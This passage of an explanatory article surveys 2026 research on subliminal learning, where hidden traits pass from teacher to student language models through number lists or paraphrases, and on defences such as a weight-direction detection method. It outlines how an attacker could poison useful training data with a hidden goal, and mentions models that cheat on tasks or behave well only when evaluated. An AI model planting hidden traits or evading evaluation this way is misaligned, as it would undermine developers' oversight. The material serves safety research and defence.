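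The system prompt also affects whether the trait appears. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen on number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that told the student it was ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in up to 98% of its answers when tested with the same system prompt, but in about 1% when tested with Qwen's usual one. Someone who tests a student with a different prompt from the one used in training could therefore miss the preference.

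The title of that paper refers to LoRA, a way of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. Nief and colleagues found that the trait passed on best with medium-sized add-ons and not at all when they trained all the weights. They concluded that LoRA causes the effect.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed in November that this is wrong. Nief's team had used the same learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, for add-ons of every size. When Feng's team tuned the rate for each size, the smallest add-on transmitted the trait best. After training on 25,800 number lists, a student with the smallest add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. But with 500,000 lists, training all the weights also transmitted the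 preference strongly.

Feng and colleagues suggest that a general preference for cats is a simpler change to a model than memorising thousands of separate lists. Anything that pushes training towards simple changes, such as a small add-on or more varied data, would then make the model more likely to pick up the trait. Their evidence for this explanation is only preliminary, but whether or not it is right, the same dataset can seem harmless in one training run and transmit a trait in another.

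### Teachers and students from different models

Cloud and colleagues found that numbers from GPT-4.1 nano passed on a preference to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen. Preferences also didn't pass reliably between most of the different GPT models they tried, even though GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions divide text into tokens in the same way. They did pass reliably between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which probably started from the same partly trained model. This fits the digit experiment, in which the student learned nothing if it started from different weights.

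Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested the idea another way, by adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student. Transmission became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, Meta's open model. If the signal depended on meanings that numbers have in every language model, the noise should not have strengthened transmission. The result makes more sense if the signal depends on arbitrary details that the two models share.

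Later work has weakened the rule without overturning it. Feng and colleagues found that number lists can pass preferences between different models, but only weakly. They also discuss a method called phantom transfer, in which the teacher answers ordinary questions in words and a filter removes any mention of its preference. These answers can influence unrelated models more strongly than number lists do. But researchers found subtle traces of the preference in the wording, which people and language models could often identify. So the answers, unlike the numbers, seem to work partly through their meaning.

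Networks with other designs could learn from the fragile features in the relabelled photographs, because the same faint patterns occur in real photographs of the class. But a number such as 574 is connected with owls only inside the model, where the same weights happen to affect both, so a model with different weights has nothing to learn from the connection. The closest parallel among the image attacks is Nakkiran's, which changed one network's answer and left other networks almost unaffected.

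### What a review of the data can miss

Reviewers of training data normally look for harmful or biased content and remove it. This works when the content causes the problem, but the owl lists contained nothing to remove. Ordinary prose can have the same effect. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher with a favourite animal paraphrased sentences, and strict checks confirmed that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. Training on paraphrases of unrelated text raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points. Paraphrases of text that contradicted the preference, which a reviewer might expect to weaken it, raised it by 18.1 points.

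An attacker could use this to poison a dataset whose content is correct and useful. Oskar Hollinsworth of the research organisation FAR.AI, who reviewed the Nature paper, described the method to Live Science. The attacker fine-tunes a model to have a hidden goal, has it write training data that other people would want, and publishes the data. Anyone who fine-tunes the same base model on that data might give their own model the hidden goal. The attacker has to guess which base model the victims will use, but that is not difficult if many developers build on the same popular open model.

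Hollinsworth thinks accidents are more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies. A company that trains a new version of a model on the previous version's outputs may unintentionally meet the condition of a shared start. If the older version had learned to cheat on its tasks, even its correct and honest-looking solutions might pass on that tendency.

Reviewers can instead ask which model wrote the data and test that model for unwanted traits. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* suggests this, and Cloud's team also recommends examining where models and data come from. But testing helps only if it reveals the trait, and a model might behave well whenever it is evaluated.

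### Removing a trait nobody has identified

The simplest precaution is to take training data from a model with a different origin. The evidence so far suggests that this greatly weakens the effect, but it would prevent a company from training a model on the outputs of its own earlier versions.

Another idea is to keep the student close to its original behaviour during training. One such method, liminal training, had worked in small language models, but when Kitkana and Arora tried it on the digit classifier, accuracy fell only from 55% to 49%. The method weakened the bias towards the teacher early in training, but the student caught up once the restriction was relaxed. Feng and colleagues found that several standard ways of restricting training make transmission stronger.

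Other defences change the training examples or remove a steering vector, but they require knowing which trait to look for, according to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026). Egan's team developed a method that doesn't require this knowledge. They use the suspect teacher to write several datasets for different tasks, fine-tune a copy of the base model on each, and compare how the weights change. The teacher's hidden trait should change the weights by about the same amount for every dataset, whereas a skill such as coding should change them much more for some datasets than for others.

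The method divides the average change in the weights along each direction by the variance of that change across datasets. Suppose three datasets move the weights by 1, 5 and 9 in a direction related to coding, and by 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 in the direction of the trait. The coding direction has the larger average, 5 against 2, but its variance is about 10.7, so it scores about 0.5. The trait direction has a variance of about 0.007, so it scores about 300. The full method also accounts for how the directions vary together.

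An engineer can then amplify the change in the highest-scoring direction and watch how the model behaves. In the team's tests, models with the amplified change began mentioning the hidden favourite animal in answers about other subjects. Removing the direction suppressed the preference and hardly affected task performance.

The method always returns some direction, whether or not the teacher has a hidden trait, so a person still has to work out what that direction does. The method can also miss a trait that some datasets transmit much more strongly than others. Egan and colleagues consider such a trait less dangerous, because a student would not acquire it reliably. But Feng's results show that the strength of transmission also depends on how the student is trained, so a trait that is weak in the test could be strong in the final model. Egan's team has so far tested the method only on preferences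 for animals.
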